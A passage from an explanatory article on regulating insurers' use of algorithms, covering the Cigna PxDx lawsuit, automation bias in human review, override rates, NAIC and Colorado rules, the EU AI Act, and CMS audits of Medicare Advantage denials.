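The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the customers had adequately alleged a breach of California's older rule on who may deny care, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors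 worked. But it suggests that a signature won't satisfy a human-review law if the person signing hasn't considered anything.

The order also shows how hard it is for patients to find out what decided their insurance claims. Three of the six people who sued lost their legal claims about PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that the system hadn't handled their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after each PxDx denial and that these three had received none.

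Drozd dismissed all the customers' claims for unpaid benefits because none of them had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The case is now about how Cigna made its decisions. The customers want the court to stop the practice and make Cigna return money it gained from it.

One of the three remaining customers withdrew in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to let the customers apply for class certification by October 29, with the final brief due in March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the case began. Another group of customers is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut, and the two cases are sharing evidence.

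### What makes a review real

Time is the easiest part of a review to check, because claims software can record when a doctor opens a file and signs off. A regulator could ask for the whole distribution of times, since a few long reviews can raise the average even when thousands of others were instant. Requiring a minimum time is less useful, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

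People who have enough time may still defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. An insurer's reviewers might defer less because they know the patient's own doctor wanted the treatment, or more if they have hundreds of cases to clear. An insurer could reduce this deference by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's.

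Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the software. They should be able to open the full medical record, ask the patient's doctor for more information, and approve care that doesn't fit the usual criteria. Their pay and job security shouldn't depend on how fast they work or how often they agree with the software. Cigna's scorecards tracked speed, and naviHealth set targets for agreement with the forecast.

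The override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reverse, puts a limit on how many errors they can be catching:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / software's error rate

Suppose 13% of the software's proposed denials are wrong, the share of improper denials that federal inspectors found in their 2019 sample. Out of 1,000 proposed denials, 130 would be wrong. If reviewers reverse 10 of the 1,000, they catch at most 10 of the 130 errors, or about 8%. An examiner therefore needs an independent estimate of the software's error rate as well as the override rate. A cheaper test is to add some files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch before any decision goes out.

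### The NAIC's bulletin and evaluation tool

Human review works for individual decisions, but nobody can review every premium that an insurer's software calculates. For pricing and other large-scale uses, regulators have relied more on internal governance.

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and roughly half the states have since issued it in some form. It tells insurers to maintain a written programme that covers their AI systems from design to retirement. Senior managers must be responsible for the programme, and the insurer should test its systems for errors and bias, keep records, and check the suppliers of any models or data it buys. Regulators can ask to see evidence of all this when they examine an insurer.

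The programme is meant to reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes", but the bulletin defines these as decisions that harm consumers by violating insurance law. Raising prices for loyal customers therefore counts as an adverse outcome only if the state treats it as unfair discrimination, and the bulletin adds no limit on what a system may maximize.

The NAIC has also drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. The questions cover how many AI systems the company uses and for what, how it governs them, how its high-risk systems work and where the data come from. Twelve states joined a pilot of the tool in 2026. The questionnaires will help regulators that don't know which systems to examine. But an insurer can describe a system's use as "renewal pricing" without revealing whether the system raises prices more for customers who are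 unlikely to leave. The NAIC's white paper on pricing had suggested a more direct question about what the model maximizes or minimizes.

### Colorado's tests for bias

Colorado goes further than the bulletin. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. Colorado first applied its governance regulation to life insurers, in 2023, and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers covered by the regulation must keep an inventory of their models and outside data, assign responsibility for them up to the board, and report to the state.

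A draft state regulation published in September 2023 would go beyond paperwork and require life insurers to test for racial differences. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. If approval rates differed by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which variables caused it.

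Such a test can find a serious harm that the insurer never intended, but it can't detect a system that overcharges people of every race equally. Suppose an insurer adds $75 to the premiums of customers who never shop around, and these customers make up 40% of each racial group. The average surcharge is $30 in every group, so the test shows no difference. The earlier comparison of customers with equal expected costs would reveal the surcharge.

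### European rules

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. These systems must have risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight. The people who oversee them must be able to override the output and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Insurers must also assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

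This category excludes car and home insurance, as well as private insurers' claims decisions. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest.

In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion on insurance AI systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, which include most systems for pricing car and home insurance. It set out how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and accuracy, with stricter expectations for riskier uses, but it created no new law.

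EIOPA's approach comes closest to examining a system's objective, because European law already requires insurers to act in customers' best interests when they sell insurance. A supervisor could argue that a model built to find customers who will tolerate a higher price doesn't meet that standard. But like EIOPA's earlier statement on price walking, the opinion leaves that argument to each supervisor and sets no price benchmark. The AI Act's requirements mainly concern accuracy, safety and rights, and an accurate model of who will tolerate a price rise could meet them.

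### Cost, duplication and federal law

Insurers object that human review is expensive. Muney told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require Cigna to hire many more of them, which "adds administrative expense to medicine." Customers eventually pay for this through their premiums, but the expense also protects them by discouraging insurers from denying small claims. A regulator that made reviews very cheap would weaken that protection.

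Insurers' trade groups have raised a different objection, that the NAIC's tool could duplicate information examiners already collect and expose trade secrets. Duplication is a reasonable concern for a company that operates in forty states and might have to answer forty versions of the same questionnaire, but states could address it by accepting one another's results. Duplication is a weaker argument against asking what a system is designed to optimize, because neither the bulletin nor a test for racial bias provides that information.

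Some technology companies and federal officials want to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers must keep complying unless Congress or a court intervenes.

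Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute doesn't normally override state insurance laws unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still write an AI law that mentions insurance or repeals this protection. For many patients, however, the older federal laws on Medicare and employee benefits already matter more than any new AI law.

### Audits and penalties

CMS has the clearest means of enforcing human review. It planned to audit insurers with about 88% of Medicare Advantage members in 2024. Its physicians would review denied requests, and its auditors would check that people with the right expertise had made the decisions. Under the audit protocol, auditors choose up to 20 services from an insurer's list and check whether the insurer's own criteria wrongly restrict care that traditional Medicare covers. If an insurer breaks the rules, CMS can demand a correction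 plan, fine it or stop it from enrolling new members.

These audits examine the criteria and the reviewers' qualifications, which are easier to check than the pressure on reviewers to agree with a forecast. An auditor who didn't check how long reviewers spent on each case could find a qualified physician's name on every denial and still miss a system like PxDx.

CMS's report on its 2024 audits emphasized coverage decisions and how insurers limit the use of care, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *2024 CMS Audit and Enforcement Report* (2025). The next year's report found recurring problems with prior authorization and appeals. It listed about $1.54 million in fines, mostly over what patients had to pay and other payment failures, according to the American Hospital Association, whose members benefit when insurers approve more care.

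Even if all of those fines had been for wrongful denials, they would have done little to change insurers' incentives. In the earlier nursing home example, the insurer saved $357,600 per 100 denials, so about 430 denials would have covered the whole industry's fines for the year. Suspending enrolment would cost a large insurer far more.

Fines are also a poor measure of whether the rule has helped patients, because an insurer might have improved its decisions to avoid being fined. Repeating the inspector general's 2019 sample would show whether the share of improper denials has fallen from 13% since the rule took effect. A larger sample could also compare insurers that rely heavily on forecasting software with those that don't.
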